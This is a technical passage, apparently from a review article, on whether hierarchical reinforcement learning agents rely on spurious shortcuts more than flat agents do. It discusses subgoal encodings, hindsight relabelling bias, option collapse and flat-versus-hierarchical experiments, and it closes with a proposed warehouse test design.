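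Now suppose the worker can see the lamp and learns by imitating recorded trips, in which the lamp pointed to the parcel's destination 95% of the time. The manager's order doesn't specify the destination, so the worker's best guess is the dock the lamp points to. The system scores 95% until the lamp becomes random, and 50% afterwards. The shortcut is in the worker, which learned it only because the manager's order was ambiguous.

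Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a limit on how much reward an encoding can cost. They also built HIRO, but here they treat a subgoal as the name of a behaviour instead of a place to reach. They write $\Psi(s,g)$ for what the worker does over the next $k$ steps when it receives subgoal $g$ in state $s$. The loss due to the encoding is

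$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\big[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy over all $k$-step behaviours, $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the best policy available to a manager that must work through $\Psi$, and the supremum gives the largest loss over all states. Both policies are optimal within their limits, so the measure excludes any loss caused by the manager's failure to learn.

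The bound depends on how closely some subgoal can reproduce the effects of each behaviour. Nachum and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They average it over the $k$ steps, with most of the weight on the last one. If this average is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and behaviour, their theorem simplifies to

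$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^k)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 19,800 $R_{\max}$ when the manager chooses at every step and about 2,070 $R_{\max}$ when it chooses every ten. Two policies can never differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$ in value, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 1% in the one-step case and 10% in the ten-step case. Longer intervals look better by this measure, but there are also far more ten-step behaviours to reproduce.

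For the docks with a shared code, $\epsilon$ is close to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. However, a large $\epsilon$ doesn't necessarily reduce reward. An encoding with no code for spinning on the spot fails the condition, but it loses no reward if spinning never increases reward.

Nachum and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss, which teaches the encoder to make the states that follow predictable from the current state and the next $k$ actions. But the guarantee concerns the worst state and behaviour, while the loss is an average over the replay buffer. If the agent has rarely visited one of the docks, merging it with the other barely raises the average, a weakness that learned state encoders share.

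### Equal distance, opposite directions

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which learns from a fixed set of recordings, trains a network $V(s,\phi(g))$ to estimate the value of being in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, so the value reflects the distance to it. An inner layer of the network, $\phi$, turns the goal into a compact code, and the manager uses these codes to specify subgoals.

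Both levels learn by weighted imitation. For each recorded stretch from $s_t$ to $s_{t+k}$, the manager learns to output the code of $s_{t+k}$, with weight

$$\exp\big(\beta\,[V(s_{t+k},g) - V(s_t,g)]\big).$$

Trajectory segments that brought the agent closer to the goal get more weight, and $\beta$ sets how much more. The worker learns the same way from single steps towards $s_{t+k}$.

Having two levels makes a noisy value function more useful, since the values of two distant subgoals differ more than the values of two neighbouring squares. Park and colleagues derive error rates for an agent on a line. If the goal is 100 steps away and the estimates have random errors of about 10%, their formula gives a flat policy a 44% chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals ten steps away, the chance is at most 16%. (The formula assumes that the errors at different points are independent.)

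Park and colleagues also prove that codes like these are good enough for choosing actions if the environment is deterministic, the values are exact and the code depends only on the goal. With their reward, this holds because an exact code can't merge two different goals. The value is zero only at the goal itself. If two goals shared a code, they would have the same value from every state, so the second goal's value would also be zero at the first goal, and the two would have to be the same place.

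In their experiments, however, they computed the code from the goal and the current state together, because this worked better. Two goals then need different codes only if their values differ at the agent's current state. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using an agent that moves left or right along the whole numbers. The distance $|s-g|$ between the state $s$ and the goal $g$ is a perfect code for predicting value, but it is the same for the goals $s+1$ and $s-1$, so the worker can't tell which way to go.

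They measure this loss by splitting the gap between the best policy and a worker that receives the state $S$ and the code $Z$ instead of the goal $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(A\mid S,G)\,\|\,\pi(A\mid S,Z))\big] = \text{modelling error} + I(A;G\mid S,Z).$$

The mutual information $I(A;G\mid S,Z)$ measures how much information the goal $G$ adds about the right action $A$ once the state $S$ and the code $Z$ are known. A code is action-sufficient if this term is zero. If the goals $s+1$ and $s-1$ are equally likely given the state and code, the term is one bit, which is all the information needed to choose between left and right. More data reduces only the modelling error, not this term.

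Hyeon and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by replacing the manager's subgoals with correct ones from an optimal run, on tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. A worker that used HIQL's value-based codes succeeded far less often than one whose codes had been part of its own training. The value function was sound, since it usually rose along the optimal run as it should. If the researchers had scored only the complete hierarchy, they could easily have blamed the manager for this failure.

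### Shaping codes through both levels

Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, QSO, that learns the codes from action values instead. They call an encoding control-sufficient if, for every state $s$ and any two targets $g_1$ and $g_2$ that the manager may set there,

$$\phi(s,g_1)=\phi(s,g_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\Pi^*(s,g_1)=\Pi^*(s,g_2),$$

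where $\Pi^*$ is the set of best actions. Targets may share a code only if they call for the same actions from the current state.

One encoder serves both levels, and training minimises the sum of two losses. The worker's loss treats the code as a goal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worker}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_l(s_t,\phi(s_t,g_s),a_t) - r_l - \gamma V_l(s_{t+1},\phi(s_{t+1},g_s))\big)^2\Big].$$

The manager's loss treats it as an action:

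$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manager}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_h(s_t,g,\phi(s_t,s_{t+k})) - R_h - \gamma V_h(s_{t+k},g)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $g_s$ is the worker's target and $g$ is the final goal. $R_h$ is the reward over $k$ steps, rescaled so that a full option carries the same penalty as one primitive action and neither loss dominates.

If the worker's action values are exact, the encoding must be control-sufficient, because two targets that share a code have the same value for every action and therefore the same best actions. This resolves the number-line example. With a discount of 0.99, stepping right has a value of −1 when the goal is on the right and about −2.97 when it is on the left. The two goals have the same overall value, but the values of stepping left and right are swapped, so the goals need different codes.

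The manager's loss has the opposite purpose, which is to encourage the encoder to merge options that are equivalent for the manager, such as walking two metres down a corridor in different parts of a building. Having fewer distinct options also lowers the paper's bound on the hierarchy's error, which has the same form as the bound discussed earlier. But the loss doesn't enforce this merging, so whether it happens depends on how networks learn.

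The experiments compared QSO with seven other methods in 11 simulated environments, using four random seeds. The table gives success rates in four of these environments and the average over all 11.

| Method | What an option encodes | Humanoid maze | 4 × 4 button puzzle | Two cubes | Teleport maze | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (flat) | No options | 1% | 71% | 20% | 47% | 29% |
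| QC (flat, short action sequences) | No options | 0% | 25% | 72% | 37% | 32% |
| HIQL | Start and target, through state value | 6% | 0% | 7% | 36% | 20% |
| OPAL | The recorded states and actions | 82% | 64% | 29% | 69% | 45% |
| SHARSA | The full target state | 30% | 74% | 72% | 53% | 46% |
| DSHARSA | The full target state | 30% | 72% | 80% | 58% | 49% |
| ASO | The full target state | 44% | 69% | 68% | 66% | 47% |
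| QSO | Start and target, through action values | 90% | 92% | 70% | 54% | 54% |

HIQL's low average fits the argument about merged directions, but HIQL also uses a simpler kind of policy network than QSO, so its codes may not account for the whole difference. ASO is a fairer comparison because it learns policies the same way as QSO but uses full target states as options. QSO's average is seven points higher than ASO's. Most of that gap comes from the humanoid maze and the puzzle, and QSO does 12 points worse than ASO in the teleport maze.

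Removing the manager's loss reduced success in a large maze with a four-legged robot from 68% to 38% but left success on the two-cube task at 70%. When the worker's loss was removed instead, the maze result held at 69%, but success with two cubes fell to 47%. Wibault and colleagues suggest that training with only the manager's loss gradually erased distinctions that the worker needs for precise movements but that don't affect the manager's values.

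In these tests, QSO's manager picked a new option at every step. When it had to hold each option for 13 steps, success with two cubes dropped from 70% to 14%, so the codes seem to contain a lot of information about the next action. A manager that can reconsider at every step is much closer to a flat policy than a manager that commits to an order is.

None of these tasks has a spurious cue. Control sufficiency ensures that a worker can carry out either order, "left dock" or "right dock", but the manager can still choose between them based on the lamp.

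### Credit for a lucky crossing

HIQL and QSO describe an option by where the agent ended up, regardless of what it was trying to do. This relabelling was useful in the T-maze, where a worker's mistakes gave the manager informative experience, but it misleads the manager when the outcome depends on luck.

In a constructed example, a manager can order its worker to cross a risky bridge or take a safe path. The reward for reaching the far bank of the river is 10, but the worker gets across only one time in ten and otherwise ends up back on the near bank with no reward. The safe path always leads to a meadow, where the reward is 5. The recordings contain 100 attempts at each option.

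| Order | Result | Episodes | Label in hindsight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | Reached the far bank | 10 | "Far bank" | 10 |
| Cross the bridge | Ended on the near bank | 90 | "Near bank" | 0 |
| Take the safe path | Reached the meadow | 100 | "Meadow" | 5 |

Averaged by label, "far bank" is worth 10 and "meadow" 5, so the manager orders the crossing. Averaged by order, the crossing is worth 1. The learning algorithm has estimated

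$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{reached the far bank}] = 10 \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{ordered the crossing}] = 0.1\times 10 = 1.$$

More data of the same kind would give the same averages. The 90 failures are in the recordings, but they are counted under an order to stay on the near bank, which nobody gave. Crossing is the better choice only if it succeeds more than half the time, but the labels don't depend on its success rate.

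This mistake is a false association between a choice and its outcome. The river can look the same in every episode, so unlike a shortcut, the mistake need not depend on anything in the manager's observation. A shortcut also earns good reward in training, whereas choosing the bridge earns poor reward from the first attempt. An agent that learns only from recordings may not encounter that poor reward until someone deploys it.

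Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that QSO, like HIQL, OPAL, SHARSA and DSHARSA, has this optimistic bias in random environments. HIQL has a further source of optimism, because its value function learns from sequences of states without actions. Park and colleagues explain that such data can't show whether a good result came from a good action or from chance, so the method in effect treats all luck as something the agent controls.

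The teleport maze contains teleporters with random exits, so the bias could matter there. But OPAL and ASO, which also label options in hindsight, did better in that maze than both flat methods, while HIQL did worse. Other differences between the methods evidently matter too.

Flat agents that relabel their goals can have the same bias. Hindsight experience replay, a common relabelling technique, is unbiased in deterministic environments, but in stochastic ones its bias can eventually hurt performance. *USHER* (2022) corrects for this with importance sampling, which reweights the examples to make up for the way relabelling selected them. *GTRL* (2026) also warns that agents trained on relabelled data overvalue lucky outcomes unless the method corrects for them or changes the distance it estimates.

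HIRO instead relabels with a subgoal that would have made the worker's recorded actions likely, so a well-executed crossing that failed by bad luck might still count as an attempt to cross. But according to *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026), whenever HIRO replaces a subgoal, the manager's original choice gets no direct training target. The method in that paper learns the values of primitive actions from the recorded steps, then uses them to estimate the value of a chosen subgoal with the current worker, given the time left before the manager chooses again. In principle, the steps at which a crossing fails would then lower the estimated value of ordering it.

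### When options collapse

An agent can also learn its options from reward instead of encoding them from recordings. The best-known method, option-critic, dates from 2017 and trains the manager, the policy inside each option and the rule for ending an option together. Its options often degenerate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Options may shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option may never end and take over the whole task, so that the agent effectively acts without a hierarchy.

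*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes one option's takeover to updating only the option that currently looks best in a given state, which gives an option that leads early a growing advantage. *The Termination Critic* (2019) found that learning when to end options, based on how predictable their final states are, can keep them from converging on the same policy. QSO avoids the problem by training on fixed-length options.

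In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) examined why option-critic improves as it gets more options. Researchers had taken this improvement as evidence that extended actions help. Liu and Jing used the method's original test, a grid of four rooms with 104 free squares, and ran the main experiments with 350 random seeds. The grid is small enough to compute the best actions for every square and check each option against them.

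The first test removed extended actions by ending every option after one step. In a version with a penalty of 1 per move, the ordinary agent needed an average of 963, 821, 377 and 117 steps to reach the goal with one, two, four and eight options. The agent with one-step options needed 963, 822, 384 and 123, so the improvement from adding options can't come from options that last longer than one step.

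Option-critic learns when to end an option by comparing the value of continuing it with the value of the best option available. Continuing can never be worth more than the best option, so training only pushes towards ending the current one. If the manager selects options by those same values, the learned rule eventually ends every option at every step. If the manager also explores, the rule can keep the current option running when the manager would have tried another, and Liu and Jing construct cases where this reduces reward indefinitely.

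In the original version of the task, with a reward only at the goal, learned endings shortened training episodes by 12% to 24% with two options but lengthened them by 11% to 37% with eight. Learned endings are therefore better described as unreliable than as ineffective.

### Squares where learning stops

Extra options helped because the policies inside them had a defect. Option-critic's original settings multiply each estimated advantage by 250 before it changes the preference for an action. Starting from four equally likely actions, an advantage of only 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability to about 71%, and 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. After that, the chosen action produces almost no further update, and the option hardly ever tries the others. An early, nearly arbitrary estimate can therefore permanently fix what the option does in a square.

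Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis when no optimal policy would take the fixed action. It affected about 59% of squares in a typical option, whether the agent had one option or eight. The table covers a version of the grid in which the agent often jumped to a random square.

| Options | Every option takes a wrong action | Some option is right, but the manager picks a wrong one | The manager picks a right one | Expected steps to the goal |
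|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 960 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 876 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 221 |

No option got better, but squares where all of them were wrong became rare. With eight options, the manager was still wrong in nearly half of the squares. It kept choosing at random one time in ten during these tests. This probably explains the large drop in steps, since a random choice can free the agent only from squares where some option works.

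To test this account, Liu and Jing copied agents halfway through training in the version with a reward only at the goal. In one copy, the options took 10% of their actions at random for the rest of training. They then tested both copies without those random actions. With a single option, the unchanged copy needed 307 steps and the copy trained with random actions needed 55, and the change helped for all 350 seeds. With eight options, the change slightly increased the number of steps, from 56 to 60.

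Neural-network versions in continuous rooms gave similar results. With one option, the original agents averaged more than 960 steps out of a possible 1,000, while those that explored averaged between 156 and 299. The square-by-square test requires knowing the best actions, so nobody can apply it directly to a large environment. The results concern option-critic and don't show that other methods gain nothing from extended actions.

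### A manager that always goes left

A collapsed set of options can make a manager look just like a shortcut learner. Suppose the "right dock" option in the warehouse is stuck on a wrong action at a doorway and never reaches the dock. Neither option then earns a reward for a parcel bound for the right dock, so using the label doesn't help the manager, and choosing "left dock" every time earns as much as any other policy. If most training parcels belong on the left, the manager will score well until the mix changes, much as CoinRun's agent did well by running right.

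A manager whose choice doesn't depend on its input uses no spurious cue. Comparing it with two other managers shows how a test could mistake one for another.

| Lamp | Label | Manager that follows the label | Manager that follows the lamp | Manager that always picks "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| Left | Right | Right | Left | Left |
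| Right | Left | Left | Right | Left |

The last two managers would get the same result if the test used only episodes with the lamp on the left and the label on the right. Episodes with the lamp on the right and the label on the left separate them, but there the collapsed manager is right by accident, so it appears to have read the label. Testing both mismatches, along with ordinary episodes, avoids this confusion.

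The two managers also need different remedies. More episodes that distinguish the lamp from the label could teach the manager that follows the lamp to use the label, but they would not help the collapsed manager while its "right dock" option still failed. Repairing that option would make the label useful to the collapsed manager, though the manager would also have to select the option again to learn that it now works.

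## Experiments that compare hierarchical and flat policies

The experiments that come closest to testing whether managers learn more shortcuts than flat policies mostly favour the hierarchical agents. In two of them, a rule that worked in training failed at test time, and the flat agent did much worse than the hierarchical one. But the agents also differed in other ways, and the manager's observations were no more compressed than the flat agent's in either experiment.

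### A reward signal that stopped guiding the robot

Cristea-Platon and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a green ball in a square arena, 5 units wide, with walls of different colours. Whenever the robot touched the ball, the ball reappeared somewhere else. They compared Director with DreamerV3, a flat agent. Both agents' world models received the latest reward as an input alongside the camera images. In training, the reward was the negative distance to the ball. An agent could therefore find the ball by looking for it in the camera images, or by moving around and checking whether the reward rose.

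At test time, the researchers held the reward at −8 until the robot touched the ball. The ball was still visible, but the reward no longer gave any guidance. They tested the agents in the training arena, in a larger one, and in two mazes with a stationary ball and new wall colours.

| Test | DreamerV3 (flat) | Director (hierarchical) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 arena, balls reached per episode | 12 | 29.5 |
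| 9 × 9 arena, balls reached per episode | 3 | 14 |
| L-shaped maze | 90% success, about 1,500 steps | 100% success, about 800 steps |
| S-shaped maze | 0% success | 60% success, about 1,200 steps |

The two agents earned similar rewards during training, so Cristea-Platon and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical agent learned to rely more on the image. If so, the flat agent was the one that learned the shortcut.

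The published counts cover only the test with the constant reward. Measuring how much each agent relied on the reward input would also require its count with the normal reward. The agents earned similar rewards in training, but that doesn't show that they reached similar numbers of balls. According to the paper, the training reward had no bonus for touching the ball, and a touch sent the ball elsewhere. An agent that hovered beside the ball could therefore earn more than one that kept touching it. The flat agent might have reached fewer balls than the hierarchical agent even with the normal reward.

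The constant −8 was also an odd choice, because the diagonal of a 5 × 5 square is only about 7.1. If the reward used the same units, neither agent had received that value in training, so the test removed a cue and also added an unfamiliar input. Either change could have confused the flat agent.

The two agents differed in more than hierarchy. Hafner and colleagues had built Director on the older DreamerV2 and given its manager a novelty bonus. DreamerV3 also repeated each action twice, while Director chose a new one at every step. Cristea-Platon and colleagues do not report how many training runs they made, so it's hard to judge how much of the gap is due to chance. Since Director's manager and worker receive the same world-model state, the experiment doesn't test the effect of giving a manager a coarser view.

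Another experiment in the same paper suggests a broader explanation. The researchers trained two-legged and four-legged robots to walk at various target speeds, with a reward of $1 - \lvert v - v_{\text{target}}\rvert$, where $v$ is the robot's speed. The reward input was now the only source of information about the target. Both agents did well near the training speeds, and the hierarchy did better outside that range. So this kind of hierarchy can use the reward input. It may cope better with unfamiliar conditions in general, which would explain the results with the ball even if both agents relied on the same cues.

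The researchers also varied how long each of the manager's goals lasted in the walking tasks. Goals lasting eight steps worked best, but the hierarchy generally beat the flat agent at other lengths too. They note that a hierarchy with very short goals is nearly a flat agent, so some of the hierarchy's lead may come from the other differences between Director and DreamerV3.

The most practical advantage appeared when the agents were trained further on the S-shaped maze. Director solved it after 220,000 steps when only its world model and manager were updated, while the flat agent needed 660,000. Updating all of Director took 960,000 steps. Training from scratch took 1.92 million steps for Director and 1.56 million for the flat agent. The gain came from keeping a worker that could already walk, and was lost when the worker was retrained.

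### A room with only one block

An older experiment in the game Minecraft tests for a shortcut more cleanly. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to follow two-word instructions such as "get blue", meaning pick up a blue block. In training, the room contained only the block that the instruction named, so an agent could succeed either by following the colour in the instruction or by picking up whatever block was there. The test added other blocks, so the two rules led to different behaviour.

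Both agents were nearly perfect with one block. With several blocks, the flat policy's success rate fell to 29%, while the hierarchical policy's fell only to 94%. If the room held three or four blocks, an agent that ignored the colour named in the instruction would succeed 33% or 25% of the time, which is close to the flat policy's score.

The hierarchy's upper level could act directly or give an instruction of its own, such as "find blue", to a base policy that had already learned to walk to a block of a given colour. This structure helped in a way that has little to do with hierarchy in general. Its instructions consisted of a skill word and a colour word, which the researchers had supplied. An instruction that the base policy couldn't carry out, such as "find red" in a room without a red block, ended the episode with a penalty of 0.5. The upper level therefore had to name the right colour,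 while the flat policy never had to name one. (With a single block in the room, the upper level could have taken the colour from the image instead of the instruction. Its success with several blocks suggests that it mostly didn't.)

The hierarchy also kept its old skill. Shu and colleagues made the flat policy in their comparison of learning speed by copying the base policy and training the copy further. If they made the flat policy in this test the same way, it could tell colours apart at first but lost that ability in rooms where colour didn't matter. The agents in the Frozen T-Maze stopped using their signal for a similar reason. Freezing part of the flat policy's network might have preserved the ability as well as the hierarchy did.

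In another test, Shu and colleagues removed a wall to turn two small rooms into one large one. This time, both kinds of policy had trained with several blocks present. Success at "get" tasks fell from 96.5% to 45.0% for the flat policy and from 97.0% to 64.8% for the hierarchy. They attribute the hierarchy's smaller drop to its upper level's persistence in calling the base policy until the agent reached the block. This benefit of hierarchy doesn't depend on which cue the agent uses.

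### How much of the benefit comes from exploration

A hierarchical agent usually gathers its own training data, and it may gather better data than a flat one. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using HIRO and four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with or without a maze. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

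The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It learned from batches that contained 70% of its own experience and 30% of HIRO's. The shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor, provided its updates used rewards summed over several steps. It should have kept failing if the hierarchy's advantage lay in how it represented decisions.

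Nachum and colleagues also tried two ways of exploring without a manager. One alternated between a flat policy trained to maximize reward and another trained to reach random locations. The other switched at random among five flat policies, all trained to maximize reward. Each scheme matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit they measured came from exploration. A smaller part came from using separate networks for separate policies, since both HIRO and the flat schemes did worse with one shared network.

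They did not test transfer to new tasks, but their finding complicates any claim that hierarchy improves generalisation. An agent that explores widely meets more combinations of features, and some of these will occur in distinguishing episodes. If a hierarchy then relies less on a cue, the reason may be its data, and a flat agent trained on the same data might do equally well. This applies especially to correlations that an agent's own habits create.

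Exploration is a less convincing explanation for the results with the green ball and the coloured blocks. In the ball arena, the reward gave the distance to the ball wherever the robot went. In the one-block room, the robot could not have found a second block by exploring. The researchers had built these correlations into the training tasks, so the hierarchies' advantage must have come from something else, such as their training objectives or their preserved skills.

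A hierarchy also doesn't guarantee good exploration. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) compared agents on tasks where it is hard to learn which actions lead to later reward. A hierarchy trained on the task reward alone did no better than flat agents, and flat agents with extra rewards for useful intermediate behaviour also got stuck. The best agent had both a hierarchy and rewards suited to its options. If only the hierarchical agent in a comparison gets such rewards, the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the hierarchy.

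### Learning from the same recordings

Hierarchical policies often outperform flat ones even when both learn from the same fixed dataset, where differences in exploration can't explain the gap. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why flat methods can't match hierarchical ones with the same data.

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) compares hierarchical and flat policies in a large maze. The hierarchical method HIQL succeeded 90% of the time and a simple flat method 16%. To test whether HIQL's better use of noisy value estimates explained the gap, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy that judged each action by its progress towards a nearby subgoal. This policy succeeded 55% of the time, so better use of the estimates explained only part of the gap.

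They trace the rest to the choice of training examples. The actions in a recording are usually good for reaching where the robot was a few steps later, but much less often good for reaching a distant goal. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby targets, so it learns mostly from good examples.

Zhou and Kao then gave a flat policy the same advantage by training one policy on nearby subgoals and teaching a second, flat policy to imitate it on the way to distant goals. They gave more weight to subgoals that brought the robot closer to the goal. On 20 sets of recordings, this method matched or beat the best hierarchical and flat alternatives, and it was the only one with any real success in the largest maze for a humanoid robot.

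Comparisons between hierarchical and flat agents therefore depend heavily on which flat method researchers use. None of these tests removed the correlation between a spurious cue and the correct choice. A flat policy trained in this way might learn a hierarchy's shortcuts along with its skill, because its training still favours subgoals according to a value function. In the warehouse example, if that function overvalued the wrong dock because of the lamp, the flat policy would learn to imitate trips there.

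### New tasks, and options that got in the way

Several studies report that learned options help an agent adapt when a task changes. Klissarov and colleagues describe experiments in a grid of four rooms in which option-critic agents coped better than flat ones after the goal or starting place changed. In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) built options from patterns in earlier behaviour. Their agents outperformed flat deep-learning agents in procedurally generated games, both on levels like those in training and on different ones. Salter and colleagues also got better transfer with a hierarchical prior, though mostly because it could represent several good choices at once.

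Whether a hierarchical policy adapts better than a flat one depends on the size of the change in the environment. In *Flexible Option Learning* (2021), agents navigated simulated rooms from a first-person view and then had to adapt to an altered layout. A flat PPO agent recovered well after a mild change, but the hierarchical agents adapted better than it did after a harder one.

A hierarchy can also generalise worse. *Multitask Soft Option Learning* (2019) trained agents on a set of tasks and then gave them new ones. Option-critic's options had access to information about the current task and became specialised for the training tasks, so they failed on unseen ones. In another test, the researchers moved the pick-up and drop-off locations, so the old options led to the wrong places. An agent that could use either these fixed options or primitive actions eventually solved the tasks, but it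 did worse than a flat policy trained from scratch.

The proposed remedy was to make the options "soft", so that the agent could adjust them for each new task. Soft options sped up learning considerably on a large grid but made little difference on a small one, where exploration was easy.

This is the clearest case of a hierarchy that generalised worse, and the options caused the failure. A manager whose options still lead to the old places can't choose well, even if it identifies the new task correctly. The experiment therefore suggests that rigid skills can harm generalisation, rather than that managers rely more on spurious cues.

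### Language models and robots on unfamiliar tasks

Recent comparisons using language models also favour hierarchy. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, trained a two-level agent called GLIDER on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The manager reads the task and the latest observation and writes a subtask. The worker reads the subtask and the same observation and chooses actions. A single language model serves as both manager and worker, and a short prompt specifies the level. The researchers also trained a one-level agent by the same methods. The table gives scores out of 100 on unseen tasks.

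| Model and training | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, imitation only | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion, both | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion, both | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion, both | 48.5 | 53.6 |

GLIDER, the two-level agent, scored higher in every comparison. But a higher score on unseen tasks can come from greater skill on all tasks rather than better generalisation. With the largest Llama model, GLIDER scored 77.4 on seen tasks and 68.3 on unseen ones, a drop of about 9 points. ETO, the strongest flat method from earlier work in the comparison, dropped by less than 6 points, from 57.9 to 52.3. With Mistral, another language model, GLIDER had the smaller drop, about 2 points compared with about 6 for ETO. These results give no consistent evidence that hierarchy itself helps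 or hurts generalisation, and ETO differs from GLIDER in more than its number of levels.

The mix of training data had a larger effect than the hierarchy. The full two-level agent scored 68.3 when a third of its recordings came from experts and the rest from less skilled agents. It scored 29.7 with only the expert recordings and 36.0 with only the less skilled agents' recordings. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert recordings are too similar to one another. Agents that learn only from them would also see few distinguishing episodes, so a fair comparison of hierarchical and flat policies has to hold the mix of data constant.

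The two-level system in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) also outperformed earlier methods on both seen and unseen tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. As with CoinRun, these high scores alone don't rule out a shortcut.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving commands to the same worker, a model that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. In the flat condition, the worker received the whole task as one command. In the other two, a planner that reads images and text gave it one short command at a time. The simpler planner received raw images and issued a new command at fixed intervals. The better planner received a written description of the scene, drew on notes from earlier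 episodes, reasoned before answering, and waited for a signal that the last command had succeeded before issuing the next.

| Simulated tasks | No planner | Simple planner | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Needing interpretation | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |

The simple hierarchy did not improve performance on short tasks. On long tasks, performance depended more on which planner was used than on whether there was one. The best planner had an unfair advantage in simulation because its descriptions used the simulator's record of which objects were touching. On a real robot without that record, it still placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 3 for the worker alone.

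The written descriptions helped the planner even though they compress the scene. The planner received them in addition to the image, so it lost no information. In principle, the image already contained the same positions and contacts, but the planner used them better as text. This fits the argument that the effect of compression depends on which features it makes easy to read.

### Why the comparisons leave the question open

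To isolate the effect of hierarchy on shortcuts, an experiment has to make a known cue unreliable, give the hierarchical and flat agents the same experience, and vary how compressed their input is. The table shows how far the main comparisons meet these requirements.

| Comparison | Broke a known cue? | Same experience? | Gave the manager a coarser view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director and DreamerV3 | Yes, but with an unfamiliar reward value | No | No |
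| Minecraft instructions | Yes | No | No |
| HIRO and its shadow agent | No | Partly | No |
| HIQL and flat methods | No | Yes | No |
| GLIDER with one and two levels | No | Similar recordings | No |
| Robot planners | No | The planner had no training on the tasks | No, the better planner received extra text |

The last column matters most for the original suspicion, because none of these experiments gave a manager less information than the flat agent.

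### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The warehouse example would make a suitable test. A robot observes the label and the lamp at the start of each episode and then carries the parcel to a dock. The experimenter controls how often the lamp agrees with the label. The design crosses two kinds of agent, flat and hierarchical, with three kinds of input:

- **Full:** the exact label and the lamp, equally easy to read.
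- **Faint:** the same information, but with the lamp as one large number and the label spread over a hundred small ones.
- **Blurred:** the exact lamp, and a label that is wrong 10% of the time.

A fixed encoder gives both agents the same output. The flat agent and the manager keep this output in their inputs throughout the episode, so neither gets extra readings or needs a better memory. The worker receives only the robot's position and the manager's order. The experimenters train the worker beforehand to reach both docks from anywhere, check that it does so reliably, and freeze it. The flat agent starts as a copy of this worker with added inputs for the label and lamp, so both agents begin with the same practice at moving.

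The lamp's reliability in training, $p$, takes the values 50%, 80%, 98% and 100%. At 50% the lamp carries no information, so any difference between the agents reflects general skill. At 100% the lamp and the label predict reward equally well, so the result shows which feature each agent learns more readily. The values in between show how often the lamp must be wrong before each agent relies on the label instead.

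Both agents first learn from the same recorded episodes, so that their experience matches. In these episodes, the robot goes to each dock equally often, whatever the label and lamp show. The recordings store the order as well as the movements, so either agent can learn from them. Every episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0, and neither agent gets a bonus for novelty. The experimenters then repeat the study with each agent gathering its own experience. Comparing the two stages shows how much exploration contributes.

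The test makes the lamp random and changes nothing else. Because the lamp points left half the time in both training and testing, neither agent meets an unfamiliar lamp setting. Reliance on the lamp is the average change in the robot's choice when the experimenter switches the lamp and leaves the label alone:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\big[\Pr(\text{goes left}\mid \text{lamp left}, \ell) - \Pr(\text{goes left}\mid \text{lamp right}, \ell)\big],$$

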